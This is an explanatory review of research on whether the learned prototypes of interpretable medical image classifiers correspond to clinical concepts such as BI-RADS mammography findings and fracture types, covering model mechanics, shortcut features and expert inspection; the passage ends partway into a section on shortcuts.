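# Whether learned prototypes in medical image classifiers correspond to clinical concepts

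## The question and what would count as a match

Part-prototype models are image classifiers that measure how strongly parts of an image match patterns learned from training images. Each pattern, called a prototype, is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents something recurring in the training images. Users see it as one or more patches from those images. The first such model, ProtoPNet, appeared in 2019 and classified photographs of birds by species. Researchers have since applied the design to mammograms, chest X-rays, CT and MRI scans, skin images and microscope slides of tissue. The design appeals in medicine because it gives doctors a visible reason along with the diagnosis. That reason is a medical one only if the prototypes correspond to clinical concepts, meaning the findings, signs, lesion types and anatomical structures that clinicians name and use in diagnosis.

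Suppose such a model classifies a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, as malignant. The screen shows a box around a bright region, next to a patch from another patient's mammogram. The explanation amounts to "malignant, because this region looks like that patch". A radiologist may see a spiculated mass in the patch, a lump with lines radiating from its edge, which is a familiar warning sign of cancer. But the patch also contains some surrounding tissue and has a certain brightness and texture. The radiologist can't tell from the screen which of these the vector encodes, or whether it encodes something radiologists have no word for.

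Pathak, Schlötterer and colleagues (2024) ran into this ambiguity with real prototypes in *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models*. They trained ProtoPNet on CBIS-DDSM, a public collection of 3,103 mammograms, and found the ten training patches that most strongly matched each prototype (its top-k patches, with k = 10). For one prototype, some of the ten showed an irregularly shaped mass with a spiculated margin, but the ten did not all look alike. Someone who saw only the strongest match could easily have called it the spiculated-mass prototype.

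The doubt arises because training normally uses only image-level labels, which give one diagnosis per image and don't indicate where the lesion is or what it looks like, according to the review *Part-Prototype Models in Medical Imaging* (De Santi, Piparo and colleagues, 2024). Any pattern that recurs in malignant images and helps separate them from benign ones can then become a prototype. High accuracy doesn't establish what the prototypes represent. When Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021) applied ProtoPNet unchanged to breast lesions in *IAIA-BL*, high validation accuracy suggested that the model had learned medically relevant features, but the image regions behind its predictions did not correspond to the medical information.

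### What radiologists have names for

Prototypes have to be checked against something outside the model, and in some medical datasets they can be compared with expert annotations. A region of interest (ROI) is the part of an image that an expert has marked as containing a finding. The expert names the finding with a term from a lexicon, which is a standard vocabulary of findings. The lexicon for breast imaging is the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS), which the American College of Radiology (ACR) maintains. It has been in use for 34 years, according to ACR's *BI-RADS* page.

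A radiologist who reports a mass picks one term for its shape and one for its margin. For suspicious calcifications (deposits of calcium) there is one term for the form of the particles, their morphology, and one for their arrangement. ACR's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025) gives these choices:

| Finding | Descriptor | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Shape | oval, lobulated, round, irregular |
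| Mass | Margin | circumscribed, obscured, indistinct, spiculated |
| Calcifications | Suspicious morphology | amorphous, coarse heterogeneous, fine pleomorphic, fine linear or fine linear-branching |
| Calcifications | Distribution | diffuse, regional, grouped, linear, segmental |

The definitions are visual and fairly exact. A margin is circumscribed when at least 75% of it has a sharp boundary with the surrounding tissue, and spiculated when lines radiate from the mass. Calcifications are segmental when they form a rough triangle with its tip toward the nipple, which suggests deposits along a duct and its branches. The form ends with an assessment category that links the findings to an action. Category 3 means a likelihood of cancer of at most 2% and leads to follow-up imaging, while categories 4 and 5 mean a higher likelihood and lead to a biopsy. Barnett and colleagues argue that a bare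 output of "malignant" or "benign" is of little use to radiologists, because they already recommend a biopsy for anything above 2%. They argue that a model would have to show its reasons, such as the type of margin, to change what radiologists do.

Few datasets have annotations this detailed. Of the three public mammography collections that Pathak and colleagues used, only CBIS-DDSM has them. Its terms combine into 132 categories, 70 for masses and 62 for calcifications. One category, for example, is an oval mass with a circumscribed margin. A prototype can therefore match the lexicon at a broad level but not at a finer one, as when it reliably shows a mass but not any one type of mass.

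The lexicon also changes. ACR announced a new version on 1 December 2025, the first since 2013 (Radiology Business, *ACR outlines key changes in the new BI-RADS guidelines*, 2025). In its list of revisions, ACR (2025) drops "microlobulated" as a term for margins and tells radiologists to call such margins "indistinct" instead. It also brings back "lobulated" as a shape and replaces "popcorn-like" and "dystrophic" with "coarse" for calcifications. A prototype for microlobulated margins therefore matched a separate term under the 2013 lexicon but now falls under "indistinct" with other margins, even though the model and the lesions are the same.

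### Four senses of correspondence

To claim that a prototype corresponds to a clinical concept can mean at least four different things:

- Place: the image regions that match the prototype fall on the right lesion or the right anatomical structure.
- Content: those regions show the same finding each time.
- Name: clinicians who look at the patches independently call them the same thing.
- Role: in the model's calculation, the prototype counts toward the diagnosis that the finding supports in medicine.

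Some researchers already assess several of these separately. De Santi's group built a part-prototype model that detects Alzheimer's disease in MRI scans and, according to a review by De Santi and colleagues, had domain experts judge its prototypes on localisation, pattern and classification. These criteria are close to place, content and role.

A prototype can easily match on place and fail on content. Pathak and colleagues found one whose top patches mostly contained irregular masses with spiculated margins but sometimes contained calcifications, pleomorphic or amorphous in form and segmental in distribution. The prototype does well on place because these patches contain marked lesions. It fails on content because a radiologist could not say whether it represents masses or calcifications. Calling it a prototype of "something suspicious" would only repeat the diagnosis, when an explanation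 should give the grounds for it, although such a prototype may be all the model needs to separate malignant from benign images.

Conversely, on CMMD, a Chinese mammography dataset, ProtoPNet learned several prototypes of the pectoral muscle, the triangular region at one side of many mammograms. Any radiologist can name it, and ACR uses its angle to define how deep in the breast a finding lies. But the muscle's presence alone is not evidence for or against cancer, so these prototypes pass on content and very probably on name, and fail on role.

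A more worrying case of the same kind comes from skin imaging. *This looks like what?*, a survey of part-prototype models (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), reproduces prototypes from a classifier of skin lesions. One prototype encodes the coloured patches that appear in the photographs only with benign lesions. It is easy to recognise and predicts the label well in the data, but it has no diagnostic meaning. Such a feature is called a shortcut. A patient with a melanoma next to such a patch could be falsely reassured.

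A prototype's role in the model and its role in medicine both need checking. Some architectures make the role in the model visible. *IAIA-BL* adds expert labels for the margin of each mass to the training, and a short companion paper, *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), lists four prototypes for circumscribed margins, three for indistinct ones and four for spiculated ones in the final model. The model uses these to score each margin type and then combines the three scores into a score for malignancy, so a reader can trace how a spiculated patch affects the result. Plain ProtoPNet has no such intermediate step. In one CMMD case that Pathak and colleagues examined, prototypes that looked similar to each other were active for both the benign and the malignant class, so even a radiologist who recognised the finding would not know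 which of the two classes it had favoured.

Name is the hardest of the four to pin down, because it depends on people as well as on the model. Radiologists disagree about actual lesions, let alone small patches of them. Barnett and colleagues cite earlier studies that found relatively low inter-rater agreement on difficult judgements in mammography. Elhadri and colleagues note another difficulty, which is that nobody has settled how fine-grained a "visual concept" should be, since a barb is part of a feather, which is part of a wing, which is part of a bird. In the breast, the levels might run from a single spicule to a spiculated margin to a mass, and two radiologists could choose different levels and both be right.

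Asking clinicians for an overall rating avoids the difficulty but provides less information. In *An explainable-by-design end-to-end AI framework based on prototypical part learning* (2025), two radiologists scored the clinical significance of five benign and five malignant prototypes from a model for breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that images the breast in slices. Overall, they found the benign prototypes more acceptable. Such scores indicate how clinicians perceive a prototype's role, but two radiologists can give the same high score with different findings in mind.

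### The case for learned prototypes, and the case against

Support for part-prototype models begins with dissatisfaction with post-hoc explanations, the most common kind for medical image classifiers. In these, a separate method, applied after training, produces a heat map of the regions that seem to have mattered. As Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) summarise in *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis*, critics complain that such explanations may not reflect how the classifier actually decided and may lack the detail to explain it. A part-prototype model computes its output from the prototype matches, so the explanation and the calculation are the same.

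De Santi and colleagues take this as the main reason for using the models in medicine. They tabulate 25 medical applications and find that most had accuracy comparable to or higher than their black-box counterparts. They also cite work on skin lesions, bone X-rays and fractures in which prototypes learned from image-level labels alone generally agreed with medical knowledge, and people could correct undesired reasoning by switching a prototype off. On this view, some prototypes can be bad as long as a clinician can see which ones. Barnett and colleagues similarly want the radiologist to be able to check the output for plausibility and overrule it when necessary.

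Critics doubt that the patches make this possible. The broadest statement of their position is the survey by Elhadri and colleagues, which first appeared in 2025 and which they revised in March 2026. They started from 1,395 papers that cite ProtoPNet, kept 53 from selected venues, and sorted the problems that those papers report. They conclude that part-prototype models "are not intrinsically interpretable in practice", because a model that learns its prototypes without supervision has no reason to give them a meaning that people understand. The problems in their catalogue that bear on clinical concepts are these:

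- Prototypes come without names. The user sees a rectangular patch that may hold several things at once and has to guess whether its colour, shape or texture produced the match, which invites confirmation bias.
- Many prototypes are irrelevant to the task and encode background.
- Many are redundant, partly because early models fixed the number of prototypes per class in advance.
- The patch on display may not be the region that drove the score.
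- Pairs of patches that the model scores as nearly identical can look quite different to people.
- Training the same model again can yield different prototypes.
- Researchers have no agreed way of evaluating any of this, and they rarely ask domain experts, because of the cost and effort.

The catalogue's 17 venues are mostly general machine-learning and computer-vision conferences, and they don't include MICCAI, the main conference on medical image computing. Much of the evidence therefore concerns birds and cars, and may not apply to medical images. A method that fails to find clean parts on a bird might do better on an ankle X-ray, where every image shows the same bones in roughly the same position, or worse on a mammogram, where the lesion is tiny compared with the image.

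The medical studies that looked closely report several of the same faults. *Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* (2024) reports a test of ProtoPNet on microscope images of breast tissue. With one prototype per class, the model reached a test accuracy of about 85%, but its malignant prototype encoded medically irrelevant material. With two per class, three of the four prototypes were irrelevant, and accuracy was still fairly high. The experiment used only one of several splits (folds) of the data, so the exact counts deserve little weight, but the result agrees with what Barnett's group saw in mammograms three years earlier.

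The other main criticism is that papers typically show a handful of prototypes that resemble something medical. Pathak and colleagues object that a few good examples are not enough to judge a model's explanations. Their own figures show how easily this selection happens. To show what each model had learned, they printed the top patches of eight "reasonable looking" prototypes, while their ProtoPNet for CBIS-DDSM had 400. The prototype that mixed masses and calcifications was among those chosen for looking reasonable. However, they also scored all the prototypes in use against the expert annotations.

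The two sides overlap. Jörg Schlötterer and Christin Seifert co-authored PIP-Net, one of the most widely used part-prototype models in medicine, as well as Pathak's evaluation and Elhadri's survey. Both sides accept that a model trained on diagnoses alone can produce prototypes with no medical meaning. They disagree about whether a clinician would notice. A patch of black background is obvious, but a clinician cannot tell that a prototype mixes two kinds of lesion if the screen shows only its best match. Elhadri and colleagues warn that people find such ambiguous prototypes the hardest to evaluate and correct.

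## How a classifier learns and uses prototypes

A prototype may encode one kind of lesion, several kinds or none, depending on how it forms during training. Three designs show the main options: ProtoPNet, PIP-Net, and XProtoNet, a variant for chest X-rays. All three can learn from image-level labels alone, but they differ in how they match an image to a prototype and in what keeps a prototype consistent across images.

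### From image to score in ProtoPNet

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, compared ProtoPNet's reasoning to that of radiologists, who judge a suspected tumour partly by its likeness to typical tumours. (The paper circulated as a preprint in 2018, and the conference version followed in 2019.) The model classifies an image in five steps:

1. A convolutional neural network, a standard type of network for images, converts the picture into a feature map. This is a grid of H × W locations with D numbers at each location. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels the grid measures 7 × 7, so each location corresponds to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Chen's group tried 128, 256 and 512 as values of D.
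2. Each prototype is also a list of D numbers. The model computes the squared distance between the prototype and every location: it subtracts one list from the other, squares the differences and adds them up.
3. It converts each squared distance d² into a similarity, log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant that keeps the result finite when the distance is zero.
4. It keeps the highest of the 49 similarities. This is the presence score, the strength of the prototype's best match anywhere in the image.
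5. For each class, it multiplies every presence score by a weight and adds up the products. A function called softmax then converts the class totals into probabilities.

The formula in step 3 gives close matches much higher similarity scores than loose ones. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0 gives a similarity of 9.2, 0.01 gives 4.6, 0.1 gives 2.4 and 1 gives 0.7.

Suppose a mammogram model has just one malignant and one benign prototype. Each prototype's weight is initially 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. If the best match has a similarity of 4.6 for the malignant prototype and 0.7 for the benign one, the malignant total is 4.6 − 0.35, or about 4.3, and the benign total is 0.7 − 2.3, or −1.6. Softmax converts these totals into a probability of malignancy above 99%.

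Taking the maximum in step 4 discards how many locations match the prototype and where they are in the image. A prototype that matches at one location can therefore score as high as one that matches at thirty. This causes little trouble when recognizing a bird by its head, since a bird has only one, but it matters more for calcifications because radiologists also describe how they are distributed across the breast.

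### How ProtoPNet's prototypes form

Chen and colleagues assign a fixed number of prototypes to each class before training, ten in their experiments. Training then adjusts the network and the prototypes together. It reduces the ordinary classification error plus two costs that depend on distances in the feature map:

- Cluster cost: Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖². For each of the n training images, the minimum runs over all locations z in the image and all prototypes pⱼ of the image's own class.
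- Separation cost: Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖z − pⱼ‖². The calculation is the same, except that pⱼ now runs over the prototypes of other classes and the result has a minus sign.

A low cluster cost means that malignant images typically have at least one location close to a malignant prototype. A low separation cost means that benign images match even their closest malignant prototype poorly. The weights of −0.5 have a similar effect, because matching a malignant prototype lowers a benign image's score for the benign class.

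The resulting vectors don't yet correspond to anything a user could look at, so Chen and colleagues replace each prototype with the nearest location vector z from any training image of the same class (pⱼ ← arg min ‖z − pⱼ‖). They call this step projection. After projection, a malignant prototype is the network's encoding of one spot in one malignant training image.

Projection could change the model's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays the same if the prototypes move only slightly and the correct class's score leads by a wide enough margin. With ten prototypes per class, that margin is at least 14 points, so the guarantee covers only very confident predictions.

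The last stage of training adjusts only the weights, with a penalty that pulls negative weights toward zero. The penalty is meant to make the model rely less on reasoning of the form "this is class A because it isn't class B". Discouraging this reasoning seems sensible for classifying birds, but radiologists use it when they call an image normal.

Several medical versions keep this scheme but change one part of it. One of them, BRAIxProtoPNet++, was designed for mammograms, and Pathak and colleagues tested it alongside ProtoPNet and PIP-Net. Its prototypes also benefit from the training of a second network that processes the whole image. It takes each prototype from a different training image to make the set more varied.

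### PIP-Net and its scoring sheet

In *PIP-Net*, Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues (2023) argued that training on class labels can produce prototypes that merge things people would keep apart. They illustrated this with clip-art pictures of two children, who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad if it contains neither. A model like ProtoPNet could represent the happy class with a single prototype that matches both suns and dogs, because it only has to tell happy pictures from sad ones. Medical diagnoses often have this structure. A cancer may appear on a mammogram as a spiculated mass or as pleomorphic calcifications, and the prototype in which Pathak's group found both kinds of lesion seems to be an example of this merging.

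PIP-Net therefore starts its training without the labels. It makes two altered versions of an image that a person would still consider alike, and produces a feature map for each. At every location in a map, a softmax turns the D numbers, one per channel, into shares that add up to 1. Each channel serves as one prototype, so if channel 12 has a share of 0.95 at some location, that location belongs almost entirely to prototype 12. PIP-Net's prototypes are thus output channels of the network itself, whereas ProtoPNet stores a separate vector for each prototype.

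Two losses shape the prototypes at this stage. The alignment loss compares the same location in the two versions. It multiplies the shares position by position, adds up the products, and takes the negative logarithm:

L_A = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″), where z′ and z″ are the lists of shares at one location in the two versions.

If prototype 12 has a share of 1 at a location in both versions of the image, the product is 1 and the loss is 0. If both versions split the location evenly between prototypes 12 and 40, the product is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69, even though the versions agree perfectly. Training therefore pushes each location toward a single prototype and keeps that assignment stable when the image changes superficially.

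A model trained only on the alignment loss could minimize it by assigning every location in every image to the same prototype. Nauta and colleagues prevent this with a loss that rises when a prototype doesn't appear anywhere in a batch of training images. They trained for ten passes through the data with these two losses, then sixty more with the class labels added.

To classify an image, PIP-Net takes each prototype's largest share over all locations as its presence score, which lies between 0 and 1. For each class, it multiplies the presence scores by weights that are never negative and adds up the products. Suppose two prototypes have weights of 4 and 2 for "malignant", and their presence scores in a mammogram are 0.9 and 0.3. The malignant score is then 0.9 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 + 0.6 = 4.2. Nauta and colleagues call this a scoring sheet, and a clinician can check it by hand. A clinician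 who decides that the first prototype has matched something irrelevant can subtract its 3.6 points, leaving 0.6.

Most of the weights should be zero so that the sheet is short enough to read. Training therefore replaces each class total s with log(s² + 1). A total of 4.2 becomes 2.9, and weights ten times as large would raise that only to 7.5. Because larger weights add so little, training tends to shrink the weights of prototypes the class doesn't need. On a dataset of 200 bird species, more than 99% of the weights ended up at zero. The explanation for one photograph contained about four prototypes for the predicted species, while ProtoPNet had 2,000 prototypes in total.

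PIP-Net's prototypes were also more consistent than ProtoPNet's. Nauta and colleagues took the ten patches that matched each prototype most strongly and measured purity, the share that showed the same part of the bird. With the same type of network (a ResNet), purity was 44% for ProtoPNet and 63% for PIP-Net. PIP-Net reached 92% with a newer type, ConvNeXt. After pretraining alone, PIP-Net's purity was 29% with ResNet and 61% with ConvNeXt, so the class labels helped a great deal on birds. They may help less in medicine, because telling 200 similar species apart requires attention to particular parts, whereas a label of "benign" or "malignant" carries much less information about what is in the image.

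### Findings of different sizes

A ProtoPNet prototype normally corresponds to one location in the grid, so it always covers about the same area. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *XProtoNet*, pointed out that this suits chest X-rays badly. A radiologist has to look at the whole heart to see that it is enlarged, while a lung nodule is a small spot. Hou and colleagues mention an earlier remedy, Gen-ProtoPNet, which allows larger square or rectangular prototypes but still doesn't adapt their size to the patient.

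XProtoNet learns the area along with the pattern. For each prototype it computes an occurrence map, which gives every location u a value M_u between 0 and 1 according to how likely the pattern is to appear there. It then multiplies the feature vector F_u at each location by this value and adds up the results:

f = Σ M_u F_u

The single vector f describes the whole area, whatever its size or shape. XProtoNet compares it with the prototype by cosine similarity, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two vectors. A large area therefore doesn't score higher merely because the sum includes more locations. One further loss term keeps the area on the map small, and another makes it move and scale with the image when the image is resized.

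Kim and colleagues tested the design on 112,120 chest X-rays with labels for 14 diseases. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random image with the disease above a random one without it. XProtoNet's average AUC was 0.820. Versions with fixed patches reached 0.786 with patches of one location, 0.792 with 3 × 3 locations and 0.772 with 5 × 5.

In one of their examples, the 3 × 3 model's prototype for an enlarged heart covered only part of the heart and had a similarity of 0.775 to an X-ray without the condition. XProtoNet's prototype covered almost the whole heart, and its similarity to the same X-ray was negative. Enlargement is a property of the whole heart, so a patch that shows only a piece of its edge cannot represent it, even if the model finds that piece consistently. But this example is a single pair of images that the authors chose.

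### From vector to displayed patch

Users never see the prototype vector, so each design needs a rule for showing a match as part of an image. ProtoPNet enlarges its 7 × 7 similarity map to the size of the image, then displays the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel at or above the 95th percentile. PIP-Net displays a fixed-size square at the location with the highest score. XProtoNet enlarges its occurrence map and outlines the pixels above 30% of the maximum.

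These rules can make the same prototype look different. Pathak and colleagues used mammograms of 1536 × 768 pixels. At the 95th percentile, ProtoPNet's rectangle would have had to enclose about 59,000 pixels. They set the threshold at the 99.9th percentile instead, which selects about 1,200 pixels, equivalent to a square 34 pixels wide if they lie close together. To compare the models, they also displayed all prototypes at the same size, as squares of 130 × 130 pixels, which is about 14 times that area. A radiologist might see only the dense centre of a mass in the small patch and call it a dense spot, but see the spiculated margin and surrounding tissue in the large one and call it a spiculated mass.

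All of the rules also assume that a location in the feature map depends mainly on the pixels at the same position in the image. Experiments on the models' responses have cast doubt on this assumption.

Each projected ProtoPNet prototype has one source patch, the image patch whose encoding replaced the learned vector. PIP-Net prototypes have no source patch, so a user can understand them only through the patches that activate them most strongly (their top-k patches).

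### What the diagnosis labels leave open

Several parts of the training favour patterns that a clinician could recognise. The cluster cost draws each prototype toward a pattern that recurs in many images of a class. Projection ties the prototype to a specific place in a real patient's image, and PIP-Net's alignment loss favours patterns that persist when the image changes superficially. But a pattern can be recurring, real and stable without being a clinical concept, and some of the same mechanisms work against the concepts in the lexicon.

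ProtoPNet's separation cost penalises any malignant prototype that also matches benign images. This removes background, which is the same in both classes. However, masses and calcifications also occur in both classes, so a prototype that represented masses in general would be penalised too, even though "mass" is a natural concept for a radiologist. The training favours whatever distinguishes malignant images from benign ones, which could be a spiculated margin or a mixture of several malignant signs with no common name.

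PIP-Net's pretraining has a different bias. With ConvNeXt, the model starts with 768 prototypes, and the pretraining loss pushes each one to appear somewhere in every batch of images. Most of a mammogram is ordinary tissue or black background, so many prototypes are likely to represent those areas. The sparse weights can remove these prototypes later, but only if they don't help predict the label.

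The choice of alterations also matters. Nauta and colleagues want changes that a person would regard as harmless, but a radiologist may object to some that other people would accept. Pathak and colleagues, for instance, augmented their mammograms by flipping, shifting, rotating and shearing them. A shear can turn a round mass into an oval one, and these are different shapes in BI-RADS. A prototype trained to stay the same under that change is less likely to distinguish between them. The same shear would probably do no harm to a prototype for a spiculated margin.

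Shortcuts are the most serious problem because they satisfy every part of the training. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) cites two earlier studies of ordinary chest X-ray networks. One network sometimes detected pneumonia from the small metal "L" or "R" that marks the patient's left or right side, and some networks for COVID-19 relied on such markers or on the brightness at the edges of the image. Suppose one style of marker appears mostly on X-rays of patients with pneumonia. A prototype for that marker would have a low cluster cost, because the marker recurs in that class, and a low separation cost, because it is rare elsewhere. It would look the same after small alterations and would closely match the training patch it was projected onto. It would also be very pure, since every top patch would show the same letter.

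Chen and colleagues found that if a prototype's nearest training patches come from several classes, it usually encodes background, and the model can drop it automatically. This method misses prototypes that encode a shortcut, because their nearest patches come mostly from one class. It might also drop a prototype that encodes a genuine finding if that finding occurs in both benign and malignant images.

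How often a prototype learned from image-level labels corresponds to a clinical concept depends on the data, especially on whether the disease itself is the easiest thing to recognise in images labelled with it. Researchers who want more certainty have to add information, such as the expert labels for mass margins that Barnett's group used.

### Positive evidence for an absence

Pointing to part of an image is an awkward way to explain a class defined by the absence of something. Radiologists call a mammogram normal after searching the whole image and finding no suspicious sign, so there is usually no single spot they could point to as the reason.

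The benign images in CBIS-DDSM contain lesions that turned out to be harmless, and some of these have recognisable features that a prototype can encode, such as an oval shape with a circumscribed margin. By contrast, a prototype for a class without lesions has no lesion to encode. VinDr-Mammo, a Vietnamese dataset that Pathak's group also used, has such a class for normal mammograms (BI-RADS category 1), and CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, has "No Finding" among its 14 labels.

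Such prototypes form anyway because they reduce the classification loss. In the sun-or-dog example, Nauta and colleagues want two prototypes, one for the sun and one for the dog. A picture with neither then scores 0 for both "happy" and "sad" on the scoring sheet. PIP-Net's designers see this as an advantage for images unlike anything in the training data, because the model can abstain when all classes score near zero. But for a sad picture in the training data, two zeros give a probability of 50% for each class and a classification loss of 0.69. If some pattern gave "sad" 4.2 points, the probability of "sad" would rise to about 95% and the loss would fall to 0.05. Training therefore favours any pattern that occurs more often in sad pictures, even though the class has no defining object. ProtoPNet's cluster cost goes further and requires every image, including the normal ones, to contain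 a close match to some prototype of its own class.

A prototype for normal tissue wouldn't help identify normal images, because the classifier takes each prototype's maximum score over all locations. A mammogram with a small cancer still consists mostly of normal tissue, so the prototype would have a high presence score there too. A mammogram is normal only if all of its tissue is normal, and a single best match can't show that. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that PIP-Net detects whether a prototype is present but doesn't count how often it occurs. The patterns that do separate normal images from abnormal ones may therefore be incidental, like the coloured patches that appeared only with benign skin lesions and gave the classifier something to detect in the benign class.

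No study seems to have measured how often this happens, but Pathak and colleagues' observations are consistent with it. In one malignant mammogram, the benign prototypes PIP-Net matched were in parts of the breast away from the lesion, and the benign prototypes BRAIxProtoPNet++ matched showed background. All three models in the study had prototypes for normal tissue and for the black area around the breast. Pathak and colleagues had expected some of these prototypes but thought they should have lower weights because they help little in telling benign from malignant.

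Some designs allow evidence against a class. XProtoNet treats each disease as a separate yes-or-no question, with three prototypes for the disease and none for its absence. It uses cosine similarity, which can be negative, so an area that looks unlike the disease lowers the score. If all three prototypes have a weight of 1 and a similarity of −0.5, the total is −1.5, which the model converts into a probability of 18%. NP-ProtoPNet keeps negative reasoning by fixing the weights of the last layer, according to *FeaInfNet* (2023).

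Wienholt and colleagues' MedicalPatchNet goes furthest in this direction, although it has no prototypes. It divides a chest X-ray into 64 squares, classifies each one separately and averages the results, so every square can count for or against a disease. Its AUC on CheXpert was 0.907, compared with 0.908 for an ordinary network.

Explanations by dissimilarity are closer to how radiologists rule out a disease, but they give the user less to look at. The user can be shown a typical nodule and told that nothing in the patient's lungs resembles it. The user then has to trust that the prototype covers the kinds of nodule that matter, because a patient with an unusual nodule would get the same explanation as a healthy patient.

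### Prototypes from models trained beforehand

A recent alternative finds prototypes after the network has been trained. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis (2026), in *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules*, use a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a big collection of images, without changing it. They divide each endoscopic image of the digestive tract into 196 patches and use the model to represent each patch as 384 numbers. They then cluster the patches of each class and use the cluster centres as prototypes, with 5 to 15 per class. The method produces short rules. One rule, in effect, classifies a patch as abnormal if it is highly similar to a certain abnormal prototype and has low similarity to a certain normal one.

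The classifier's accuracy was close to that of standard classifiers using the same features. On images from capsule endoscopy, in which the patient swallows a small camera, its AUC for telling abnormal from normal was 0.80, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative. On a conventional endoscopy dataset, both reached 0.99. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis leave clinicians' evaluation of the prototypes to future work.

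Vasilakakis and Iakovidis's method handles normality more naturally than taking a maximum does. Normal tissue has its own prototypes, the model classifies every patch as normal or abnormal, and the image is abnormal if at least half of its patches are. But it is still unclear what an abnormal prototype means. The labels apply to whole images, so the method copies the label "abnormal" to all 196 patches, including those that show healthy tissue next to a lesion. Vasilakakis and Iakovidis warn that this may bias the abnormal prototypes toward the lesion's surroundings. A small polyp also can't fill half of the patches, so the model can flag it only by counting nearby tissue as abnormal. In real capsule images of polyps, an average of 124 of the 196 patches counted as abnormal. Some of those polyps may have filled most of the frame, but the figure is also consistent with prototypes that encode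 the setting in which polyps appear. For a third dataset, which included outlines of the polyps, Vasilakakis and Iakovidis took the patch labels from the outlines, which avoided the labeling problem but required expert annotation.

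## Prototypes compared with medical standards by inspection

The most direct way to check a prototype against clinical concepts is to look at its patches with someone who knows the anatomy. In *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) trained PIP-Net on four medical datasets and looked at the patches that matched each prototype most strongly. For hip and ankle fractures, they also compared the prototypes with medical literature and classification standards, with help from a trauma surgeon at the Dutch hospital that supplied those X-rays.

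Each dataset had only a yes-or-no label:

| Dataset | What the label records | Accuracy | Prototypes in use | Average found per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | malignant skin lesion | 94.1% | 119 | 13.8 |
| MURA | any abnormality in a bone X-ray | 82.1% | 75 | 7.6 |
| HIP | hip fracture | 94.0% | 99 | 7.4 |
| ANKLE | ankle fracture | 77.3% | 29 | 2.5 |

A prototype is in use if it has a non-zero weight for at least one class. The number in use depends partly on how long training runs. On MURA, the share of zero weights kept rising during training while predictive performance stayed fairly stable. Nauta and colleagues note that a smaller set of prototypes is easier to read but can represent fewer separate concepts, so each prototype is more likely to mix several.

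PIP-Net's accuracy on ISIC is misleadingly high because about 88% of the test images show benign lesions, so a model that called every lesion benign would score about 88%. PIP-Net recognised 97.7% of the benign lesions but only 67.0% of the malignant ones.

The X-ray labels have a different weakness because each image took the label of the whole examination, which usually includes several X-rays from different angles. An image could be labelled "fracture" even if the break was visible only from another angle. Training on such an image rewards the model for using any other feature that occurs with fractures.

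### Ankle fractures and the Weber classification

Many ankle fractures involve the fibula, the thinner of the two lower-leg bones, whose lower end forms the bump on the outside of the ankle. The Weber classification sorts these fractures by their height relative to the ligaments that bind the fibula to the tibia (the shinbone) just above the joint. Weber A fractures are below these ligaments, Weber B fractures are level with them, and Weber C fractures are above them. A higher break is more likely to involve torn ligaments and an unstable joint, so the type helps surgeons decide whether to operate.

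The ANKLE labels come from administrative codes for "ankle fracture" and "ankle distortion", which here means an injury without a fracture, and don't include Weber types. The most frequent prototype consistently marked fibula fractures. Nauta and colleagues matched it to Weber B, the most common type, though it also responded to Weber C fractures with lower presence scores. Another prototype consistently marked the tip of the medial malleolus, the bump on the inside of the ankle, where fractures are also common. Nauta and colleagues conclude that PIP-Net can distinguish between types of fracture although it learned only from yes-or-no labels.

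The evidence supports part of this conclusion. The model separated breaks on the outside of the ankle from breaks on the inside, an anatomical distinction that the labels don't contain. But Weber B and Weber C fractures share a prototype and differ only in how strongly they match it. A middling presence score could mean a Weber C fracture or a Weber B fracture that matches weakly, so a surgeon couldn't use it to tell the type. "Fibula fracture" would be a safer name for this prototype than "Weber B". The study describes no prototype for Weber A.

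Only 8 of the 29 prototypes counted toward a fracture, and the other 21 counted only toward its absence. Two of those 21 covered the place where the tibia, the fibula and the talus (the bone beneath them) meet, one only in front views and the other in side views. Nauta and colleagues consider this reasonable, because Weber B fractures usually end at this joint and a widened gap between the bones there is a known sign of injury. Since ankle fractures concentrate in a few places, an intact joint is useful evidence against a fracture, though it can't rule out a break elsewhere.

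A few prototypes with lower weights marked soft tissue at the top of the foot or ankle, which had no apparent medical relevance. Across the hip and ankle data, Nauta and colleagues report that each prototype usually marked the same anatomical site across images. Most of these sites were medically relevant, but the paper doesn't give a count.

### Hip prototypes near the fracture

The two most important fracture prototypes in the HIP dataset were just as consistent in their location, but harder to interpret. One marked the joint between the femoral head (the ball at the top of the thigh bone) and its socket. The fractures in these images often lay slightly below the femoral head. Nauta and colleagues suggest that white lines in the patches might be signs of arthritis and bone degeneration. Both become more common with age, as do hip fractures.

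If that reading is right, the prototype encodes a risk factor. It would raise the fracture score of an elderly patient with a worn but unbroken hip. A radiologist could name what it shows, but wouldn't accept it as evidence that the bone is broken.

The other prototype marked the lesser trochanter, a small bump on the inner side of the upper thigh bone. In some images the fracture ran through this region, so the prototype fell on the break. In others the fracture was higher, in the neck of the bone, and the prototype marked a spot below it. Nauta and colleagues leave open whether those spots contain real evidence of a fracture or whether the model had learned a shortcut.

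### When metal is a sign and when it is a shortcut

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines a shortcut as a predictive feature that has no causal relation to the task. The same object can therefore be a legitimate sign in one dataset and a shortcut in another.

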